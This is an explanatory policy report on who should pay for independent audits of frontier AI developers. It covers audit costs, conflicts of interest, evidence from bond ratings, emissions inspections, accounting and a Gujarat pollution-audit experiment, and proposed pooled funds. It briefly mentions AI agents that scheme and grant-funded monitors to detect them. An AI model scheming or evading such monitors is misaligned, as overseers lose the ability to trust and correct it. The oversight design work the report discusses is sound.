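The cost of fixing problems doesn't really belong in the total, although a finance department may include it. The flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring existed before METR arrived. If an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own safety framework, the repair costs money that the developer should already have spent to keep its promise. False alarms are the exception, because the audit does cause the expense when an auditor's mistake leads the developer to work for a month on an unnecessary fix.

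### Deeper audits and continuous monitoring

Audits at higher assurance levels require more people, months and systems. The assurance level also affects how often the auditor must return. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking again after events such as a major release, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically and continuously.

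Even shallow audits get expensive when releases are frequent. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a developer that bought an AAL-1 audit for every release would pay for 3.3 audits a year, or $1 million to $2 million at the published estimate. The same money could buy an AAL-2 audit, which also covers how the company is run. Repeat audits should get cheaper once the auditor knows the systems, so the real total is probably lower, but a company that releases models often has a decent financial case for buying the AAL-2 audit instead.

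For continuous monitoring, someone has to build tools that record which models are running and raise an alert when a safeguard changes, and the developer's engineers have to connect them to live systems. The software is then cheap to run, but people still have to investigate the alerts. The first year of an AAL-3 engagement should therefore cost noticeably more than the second.

The published estimate looks least convincing for AAL-4. AAL-3 and AAL-4 share a single figure, "several million dollars annually", but AAL-4 requires several separately selected audit teams with no common dependencies. Two teams of fifteen would cost $14 million a year in labor alone. AAL-4 also requires unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. Tens of millions a year seems more realistic, though AAL-4 isn't feasible yet and nobody has tried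 to buy it.

### How far automation can cut the bill

AI can already do some checking very cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that looks for errors in benchmarks.

Auditing a 500-task benchmark with an AI agent costs about $200 to $400. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* attributes the low price largely to caching, which lets the agent reread the same material at a tenth of the normal rate. A company is much harder to audit than a benchmark, but a good part of the work consists of comparing documents and logs with what the developer promised, and similar tools could plausibly do much of that reading.

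The possible savings on running the tests depend on the type of test. Hugging Face reports that researchers can cut the computing for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The best methods for agent tests cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method reduces it for tests in which the AI has to train other models. *EarlyEval* shortens agent tests by predicting partway through a task whether the agent will succeed and stopping the run once the prediction is certain enough.

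These shortcuts work for ranking models, which usually isn't an auditor's goal. A ranking can stay accurate after most of the questions are dropped, but estimating how often a model does something dangerous requires enough attempts to observe it. Stopping a long task early may also miss the worst behavior if it tends to come late.

Sharing results may be better value. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same evaluation, and that publishing full records in a common format would let the next group build on them. An auditor couldn't simply trust records the developer supplied, but it could rerun a random sample of the evaluations and spend the rest of its budget on new tests.

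Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs over time, but they add that higher stakes may justify spending more on computing, which could cancel the savings. That is plausible. If automation halved the labor in the ten-person audit, it would save about $1.2 million, and running nine models through nine benchmarks eight times would cost more than a quarter of that.

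## When the developer chooses and pays its auditor

Under every law, bill and pledge described above, the developer chooses its own auditor and, in practice, pays for the audit. This auditee-pays arrangement is common in business, where companies hire the accountants who check their books and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Its weakness is that the auditor reports on the people who decide whether to hire it again, which puts pressure on it to please them. How much this matters for frontier AI depends on how strong that pressure is and whether rules can offset it while the developer still pays.

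### Where the pressure comes in

A developer can influence an audit at four points, and it needn't ask for a lenient report at any of them.

When choosing an auditor, a developer can invite several firms to bid and ask how each would approach the work. Standards for frontier AI are loose, so honest firms will differ on how much evidence they want before agreeing that, say, a safeguard against bioweapons misuse is effective. The developer can hire the firm that wants the least evidence. Outsiders have little chance of noticing, because the contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind often refers to outside testers without naming them.

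Next, the developer and the auditor negotiate scope and price. A firm that proposes to examine more systems will also charge more, so a developer can reject the more thorough bid because of its cost, perhaps sincerely. Desai warns that customers may then mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

The third point is the draft report. Auditors have a good reason to show clients a draft, since clients can catch factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have fixed opportunities to correct errors, with a record of their objections and arbitration for remaining disputes. If there is no record, a "material deviation" in the first draft can become a "recommendation" in the last without readers knowing. For evidence of similar pressure, Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX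 on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In these surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An outside auditor has more distance than an employee, but it can still lose the client.

Finally, an auditor may want its contract renewed. The compulsory audits are annual, so each report comes out before the developer has chosen next year's auditor. A nonprofit that charges nothing is in a similar position if it hopes to get access to the developer's next model.

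### What honesty costs the auditor

A small model helps to show which rules would relieve the pressure. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to report it in full. Doing so raises the chance of losing the client by *d*. The client brings in a yearly profit of *m*, and the auditor discounts future income at a rate of *r* a year, so an indefinite stream of those profits is worth *m* / *r* today. On average, honesty therefore costs the auditor

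*d* × *m* / *r*.

An auditor that knowingly leaves a problem unreported has an expected loss of *p* × *S*, where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the leniency and *S* is the penalty, including fines, damages and lost business. An auditor that cared only about money would report the problem only if *p* × *S* were more than it would lose by reporting.

The following numbers are invented. Let *d* be 0.5, *m* $2 million and *r* 0.1. The client is then worth $20 million to the auditor, and an honest report costs the auditor $10 million on average. If *p* is 0.05 and *S* is $50 million, leniency costs $2.5 million on average. Honesty would become cheaper if the chance of discovery rose above 20%, the penalty rose above $200 million, or the added chance of losing the client fell below 12.5%.

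In this model, banning contingent fees achieves little. If the developer had offered a $500,000 bonus for a clean report, honesty would have cost the auditor $10.5 million. The ban reduces that to $10 million by removing the bonus, but it doesn't change *d*, because the developer can still hire another auditor next year. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both ban contingent fees for compliance audits, but neither restricts the developer's freedom to switch auditors.

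The model leaves out auditors' consciences and professional pride. It also treats a firm as a single person, though the partner who runs an audit may gain or lose far more from it than the firm does. And nobody has measured *d* for frontier AI. It may be fairly low now, since a developer that dropped METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing. If so, it will probably rise as more firms enter the market, as nearly everyone who favors audits hopes they will.

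### Evidence from credit ratings

Bond ratings offer a good test of whether it matters who pays, because the two main American agencies changed who paid them at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

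The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain or the issuer had more at stake, such as those that probably brought higher fees. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

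But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same changeovers and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later. These results and the earlier ones could both hold if the agencies learned more about companies in general but flattered their most valuable clients. An auditor of frontier AI that behaved this way would be well informed, but least reliable about the biggest developers.

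A different payer can also bring a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward what a paying investor would prefer. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinize the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but anyone designing another way to pay for AI audits should consider which findings the new payer would prefer.

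### Evidence from vehicle inspections

Emissions testing in New York State comes closer to the model because it involves no contingent fees. The state fixes the price of a test, and inspectors mostly earn an hourly wage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year, so inspectors had a reason to pass cars that should have failed.

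Competition made the inspection facilities more lenient. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for mileage, make, model, age and neighborhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival reduced failures by slightly more than 1%.

Bennett and colleagues checked in several ways whether fear of losing customers was the cause. The effect was absent at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility. It was also absent for cars from 2001 onward, which were tested under a stricter protocol that made cheating harder. Facilities in their first year of business responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established facilities did. This is worrying for AI, where many of the audit firms will be new.

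The test fee was only about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Facilities could earn much more from repairs. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and gross margins on such work were typically around 50%. To catch cheating, the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, including at least one at every facility. It revoked 66 licenses that year and suspended 109, a total equal to less than 2% of the facilities in the study.

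Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied vehicle emissions tests after a state tightened its limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed. Few owners could have repaired their vehicles that quickly, so inspectors were probably adjusting results to fit the new limits.

Car inspections differ from frontier audits in many ways, so the size of the effect won't carry over. A frontier auditor may have only two or three customers, so losing one would matter far more to it than to a garage with thousands. An AI auditor also writes judgments and can soften a finding without falsifying anything, whereas a car passes or fails on a machine's reading. Both differences suggest there is more room for leniency in AI audits.

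### Evidence from company accounts

Research on financial auditors is less settled. Much of it examines whether auditors go easier on companies that also buy consulting or other services from them. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that American companies that bought more of these services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts and showed more signs of manipulating their reported earnings. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company in financial distress might not survive.

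The model provides one possible way to reconcile the two. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue, so both *p* and *S* are high. If a company slightly overstates its earnings, the overstatement rarely comes to light and rarely ruins anyone, so both are low. A frontier audit probably resembles the earnings case in most years, since a developer can have weak safeguards for a long time before anything goes wrong.

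Enron is the standard example of failure. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and also advised the energy company. Brundage and colleagues put the fees at $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, and point out that Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

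Andersen lost its whole business, which brought in about $9 billion a year worldwide. Enron's fees were less than 1% of that, so under the model Andersen had strong reason to be strict. But the partners in charge of the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did, and Andersen rewarded them for keeping the client happy.

### The case for letting developers pay

The biggest practical advantage of direct payment is that it can begin at once. The signatories of the White House accord need only sign contracts to meet their December deadline, whereas a public fund would first need a legal basis, a staff, and rules for selecting auditors. Developers can also pay market rates for scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues observe that government agencies often can't match private salaries.

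Another argument is that a developer might be more open with a firm it has chosen and trusts. In bond rating, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* attributes the improvement in ratings to contracts between agencies and issuers, which should help non-public information to flow. The argument has some force for voluntary work but less for compulsory audits, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give the auditor a right to the material it reasonably needs, whoever pays.

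Reputation should also restrain auditors, since a report from a firm known for whitewashing is worth little to the developer that bought it. But this restraint depends on mistakes coming to light. When a highly rated bond defaults, investors get evidence about the rating agency's reliability. If an auditor is too lenient in judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the mistake may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after a catastrophe.

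In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) give the most developed defense of making developers the paying customers. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of those customers.) In their scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low risk that criminals can misuse a model. Private regulators then apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Developers must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The government keeps measuring the outcomes and suspends or revokes the license of any regulator that falls short.

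Hadfield and Clark argue that these regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a lenient one would lose its license. They also expect the market to attract private investment in better testing methods, which they doubt governments would build themselves. For biological weapons, they suggest that an expert panel could license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to misuse.

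The argument works best where outcomes are easy to count. Hadfield and Clark's examples include self-driving cars, for which a government could track accident rates. Catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully be too rare to count, so the panel would have to judge a regulator's methods instead of its results. A regulator whose methods look sound on paper might go easy on its clients for years and still keep its license.

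The small number of customers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark accept that the threat of a regulator losing its license must be realistic, that each field needs several regulators, and that developers must be able to switch between them easily. But a handful of very large developers can't support many regulators, and a government that has licensed only two will hesitate to shut one down. Easy switching also raises *d*.

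New York's emissions program looks a lot like a small regulatory market. The state sets a standard and licenses private testing firms, and drivers must buy a test but can choose the firm. The firms competed for customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that their scheme requires the government to check outcomes continually, and that New York rarely punished anyone. But a regulatory market for frontier AI would need much better enforcement than New York managed for cars, and its standard would be vaguer.

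### Which safeguards could work

The EU's Digital Services Act keeps the auditee-pays model but adds restrictions. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't accept contingent fees, and can't have audited the company for more than ten consecutive years or sold it related services in the previous 12 months. Illinois has adopted only the ban on contingent fees. The usual safeguards each affect a different part of the auditee-pays arrangement, and some suit frontier AI much better than others.

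**Limits on fee dependence.** Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. The model gives a rationale for this. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally profitable clients and would lose all of them if anyone discovered that it had been lenient. The penalty *S* is then *n* × *m* / *r*, and honesty pays whenever *p* is greater than *d* / *n*. With *d* at 0.5, as before:

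| Number of equal clients | Share of income from each | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |

Frontier auditors would struggle to meet such a limit. Even a firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees and with no other income, would get about 17% of its income from each and break both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also work for non-frontier companies. A large accounting firm, by contrast, would easily meet a 10% limit, as Andersen would have with Enron. For firms of that size, the rule should probably be based on how much the lead partner's pay depends on one client.

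**Rotation.** Requiring developers to change auditors periodically limits how much future profit an auditor can put at risk by reporting honestly. With the invented numbers above and a five-year limit, honesty in the first year costs the auditor about $3.2 million instead of $10 million, because only four more years of profit are at stake. The cost falls to $0.9 million in the fourth year and zero in the fifth. A ten-year limit like the EU's is much less effective, because honesty in the first year still costs $5.8 million.

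A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would work even better. It would bring *d* close to zero for the whole period, leaving only the auditor's hope of being rehired afterwards. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act appears to prevent a developer from signing such a contract voluntarily. But the developer also couldn't dismiss an incompetent auditor, so the contract would need to let a neutral party end it for poor work. Rotation also requires several capable firms, and each new one needs time to learn the developer's systems.

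**Bans on consulting.** In New York the temptation came from repair work, and Enron paid its auditor more for consulting than for the audit. If the auditor in the example earned another $2 million a year from advising the developer, an honest report would cost the auditor $20 million on average. A ban on consulting is simple to write and fairly easy to check, and it stops auditors from reviewing their own designs. American law restricted consulting by auditors after Enron, although Brundage and colleagues note that auditors still depended on their clients. For AI, the main drawback is that developers would have to choose between a scarce expert's advice and that expert's audit. That seems acceptable, at least for the firm that leads the audit.

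**Cooling-off periods and shareholdings.** An individual auditor may soften a report in the hope of a job at the developer, whatever happens to the firm's contract. A waiting period before people can move between auditor and developer addresses this directly, but a long one could leave few qualified auditors, because many of them have recently worked at a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may not be able to sell their shares quickly, which further reduces the number of people who could lead an audit.

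After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board's inspections detect problems but don't prevent them all, and its inspectors have repeatedly complained of careless work and box-ticking.

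The small number of frontier developers is a problem for fee limits, but it makes audits easier to check. An overseer might have only ten or so to review each year, so it could repeat a large share of the work. If it re-examined half of the audits and spotted a softened finding 40% of the time when it did, the chance of discovery would be 20%, the break-even point in the invented example. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this approach, since the government could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

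**Liability.** The threat of a lawsuit raises *S*, but the FRONTIER Act would largely remove it for IVOs. Proving the exception for willful misconduct would require clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable as a matter of law. The bill also forbids IVOs to make knowing misstatements in their reports, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. The remaining threat is license revocation, which, as the table implies, matters least to an IVO with one or two clients. The immunity does not cover auditors who carry out the bill's compliance audits, unless they are also licensed IVOs.

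**Standard terms and signatures.** Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor that accepts less access or gives up the right to publish. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing, so outsiders can at least compare terms. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from accounting that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. The FRONTIER Act would require a signature on both of its reviews. It would also let the IVO decide how often to report beyond the six-month minimum and require it to disclose any material limits on scope or access, which would remove both subjects from the fee negotiation.

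The most useful combination of safeguards seems to be a fixed term, a consulting ban and an overseer that repeats a good share of the auditor's work. Together they reduce what the auditor can lose by displeasing the developer and make it more likely that someone will discover a lenient report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and none of the other safeguards really deals with that either. The developer can choose a firm that is sincerely easy to satisfy, which would write a lenient report without any pressure.

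### The advice to move away from this model

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the field should move toward payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. They too think a ban on contingent pay isn't enough, and they add that switching payment models will be easier before the industry grows. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and for progress toward alternatives by the end of the year.

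Their appendix on payment lists several alternatives: insurers, pools of money run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry levies, and combinations of these. They suggest that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but endorse no model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is one of the few direct tests. Endorsing no model is reasonable for researchers, but it doesn't give much help to a legislator who has to write a payment clause.

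By early December 2026, none of the main new rules had moved away from letting developers choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would have IVOs disclose their funding and undergo yearly reviews of their independence, which could eventually supply evidence for a change, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

The delay could soon become a problem for AAL-3 audits, which the developer is not allowed to fund. If Brundage and colleagues were right that the technology might be ready in early 2027, auditors might be able to do the work before there is an acceptable way to pay them.

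## When developers pay into a fund and someone else chooses the auditor

A pooled fund might be an acceptable way to pay for AAL-3 audits. Several developers would pay into the fund, and its staff would select and pay the auditors, so no developer could pick its own auditor or bargain over the terms.

### How a pooled fund works

A contribution formula fixes in advance what each developer owes, so a developer can't withhold money after a harsh report or offer more for a gentle one. But the formula achieves little if each developer can still hire its own auditor and send the invoice to the fund, because auditors would be as keen to please developers as before.

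A separate body holds the money and signs the contracts with auditors. Its staff write the scope of each audit, so a developer can no longer turn down a thorough proposal by calling it expensive. They can also keep a record of the changes the developer asks the auditor to make to the draft report.

The rule for assigning auditors probably matters most. The fund could draw a firm at random from a list of qualified auditors, or rotate firms on a fixed schedule. Either way, a developer can't pick a firm because its honest judgments tend to be lenient. None of the safeguards for direct payment really prevents that. The developer also can't threaten to drop the auditor next year, so an honest report no longer puts the auditor's future income from that client at risk.

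A fixed fee stops audit firms from underbidding one another by planning to do less work. But it also lets an auditor increase its profit by doing less work once hired, since it earns the same for two weeks' work as for two months'. The fund therefore needs someone to check the auditors, for instance by repeating part of their work without warning.

A fund doesn't remove the lure of consulting work or a job at the developer, so consulting bans and cooling-off periods would still be useful.

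### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for combining these measures comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment the researchers ran with the regulator during 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement.

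The existing system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

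The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to buy these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
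- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The bonus wasn't a contingent fee in the usual sense, because it rewarded accuracy and not a favorable result.

Where plants hired their own auditors, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. For airborne particulates, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of the reported readings were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit.

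The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but didn't end them. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore wasn't due to better auditors joining the scheme.

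Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollutants at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had less reason to clean up. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

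They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers changed everything together. They had too few plants to test each part alone, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the higher fee. There are some clues:

- Doing the job properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, but the scheme paid them only 21,000 rupees more on average. Higher pay alone would not have made honesty profitable for most of them.
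- Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy bonuses began, although something else could have changed at the same time.
- Audit firms that had recently faced a repeat measurement at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants.

These clues suggest that checking the audits and paying auditors for accuracy produced much of the improvement, so it would be a mistake to expect an 80% improvement from the random draw alone.

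Gujarat came close to doing that. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) records that the state introduced random assignment and predetermined fees in January 2015. It also records that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves, with no repeat measurements on site to show whether the auditors were honest.

The experiment also didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The plants therefore had no contributions to resent or bargain over. Under the statewide scheme, plants do pay a fixed cost for their audits.

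### What may not carry over to frontier AI

The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, whereas a fund for frontier AI might find three or four that could lead an audit. With three firms and a fresh draw each year, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of keeping the same auditor. A lenient firm would keep getting a third of the work because the fund would have nobody to replace it with. A random draw could also send specialists in AI deception to assess biological risks, so the fund would probably have to draw a lead auditor and let it subcontract.

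Changing auditors often would also be expensive. Auditors in Gujarat visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, but an auditor of an AI developer may need weeks just to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors face such start-up costs. Three years seems reasonable for frontier AI.

Checking the auditors would be harder still. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, and if the two readings differ widely, one is probably wrong. Two honest AI auditors can examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are adequate, and the developer may have changed the model between audits. Auditors paid for accuracy could then end up being paid to agree with whoever checks their work.

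Planting a flaw might partly solve this, since it would test the auditors' diligence, though not their judgment. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the party paying for monitoring changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A fund could arrange with a few of a developer's engineers to loosen a monitoring rule in a test environment, then see whether the auditors notice.

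Developers also have secrets that a textile plant doesn't, so a developer might reasonably object to an auditor that also advises a rival or has poor security. The fund would need to consider such objections without letting developers reject every strict firm. A fair compromise might be to allow a developer one objection per draw, with written reasons.

An independently chosen auditor still needs access to the company it audits. About 30% of the audit reports due from the Gujarat plants never arrived, under either system, although some of those plants had closed or claimed exemption. Honest reports changed plants' behavior because the regulator was willing to act on them. It had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. A frontier developer will respond to an honest report only if a bad report has consequences for it.

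Finally, auditors may be less lenient to begin with, which would leave less for a fund to correct. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can restrain auditors better in a market with few firms, but add that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed a pooled fund for AI. The proposal was inspired by the origins of TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. TÜV began when more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect steam boilers, after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

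The proposed AI Assessment Fund would collect 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The top companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so each would have owed about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. The proposal doesn't specify how the fund would match assessors to companies, and it doesn't include repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

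Capital spending has since grown enormously. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four large companies' own forecasts for 2026, and the last column below shows each forecast multiplied by the 0.05% rate.

| Company | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
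| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

These are upper limits, because the proposal counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total in the third quarter, and even that share includes a lot besides AI.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that most need auditing, might owe comparatively little. They rent much of their computing capacity, so a good part of the spending on their behalf appears in the accounts of cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft would together owe up to $195 million, over half the total, although neither has signed the White House accord.

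The original rate would also now raise more than the audits need. At the cost per staff-year implied by AVERI's budget, $360 million would pay for more than 770 people, but the whole specialist workforce is only a few hundred. The sum is also roughly four times the £66 million a year that the UK AI Security Institute receives, according to Brundage and colleagues. Sending a fifteen-person team to each of ten developers for a year would cost about $70 million in labor. Doubling that to allow for computing, secure facilities and repeat checks gives $140 million, or about 0.02% of the four companies' capital spending. The original rate would make more sense if AAL-4 audits became feasible, since those could cost tens of millions of dollars each.

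A fixed percentage of capital spending is a poor way to set the budget. The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks their total could reach a trillion dollars in 2027. The fund's income would then rise to $500 million even if the number of developers stayed the same. In a slump, its income would fall just when developers might be tempted to spend less on safety. It would be better to work out what the audits should cost and use a formula only to divide the bill.

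### A small voluntary precedent

Developers have already pooled money for safety on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has an AI Safety Fund. The fund began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million from backers that include the four companies and several philanthropists.

The fund pays for research, including work on how to evaluate models, but doesn't commission audits of its backers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. These grants may give future auditors better tools,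 but they don't require grantees to tell a backer when the backer's safeguards are inadequate.

The fund shows that competing developers can finance shared safety work, but also how little they have given voluntarily. If the four companies in the table contributed 0.05% of their capital spending, they would raise $10 million about every ten days.

The fund's management has become less independent too. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute, the outside organization that first ran the fund, as a precedent for administering their own. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the fund itself. That may be fine for research grants, but if the fund paid for audits, an industry body founded by some of the audited companies would choose the auditors.

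### Compulsory levies in other industries

Regulators in several industries collect compulsory fees from the companies they oversee. Most of these fees pay for officials or overseers, so none is an exact model for a fund that hires private auditors.

Listed American companies pay a yearly support fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. Each company's share depends on its market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the Board's budget. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A similar fee for AI could pay for repeat checks, which Gujarat left out, even if developers kept hiring auditors directly. This would be a much smaller change than a full pooled fund and probably easier to pass into law.

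Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million when they apply for approval of a new medicine that needs clinical data, and they don't get the fee back if the agency turns the drug down. In return, the agency commits to deadlines for its reviews. Congress has to renew the fee program every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. No single company can punish a strict reviewer by withholding its fee, but the industry can bargain over how the agency works before each renewal.

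The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them by the hour for work on their own applications and inspections, and covers most other costs through annual fees. The annual fee is the same for every operating power reactor and has recently been around $5 million. An AI fund could split its costs the same way, with each developer paying an equal share of the fixed costs plus an hourly charge for its own audit. Hourly billing would encourage developers to keep their records in order, but it would also give them a reason to complain about thorough auditors.

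The EU's Digital Services Act has the most relevant levy, because it falls on large technology companies. Very large platforms and search engines buy their own audits and also pay the European Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the fee must be proportionate to a service's average number of monthly users, and the law caps it at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. That would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI, because a developer can lose billions of dollars while training very capable models.

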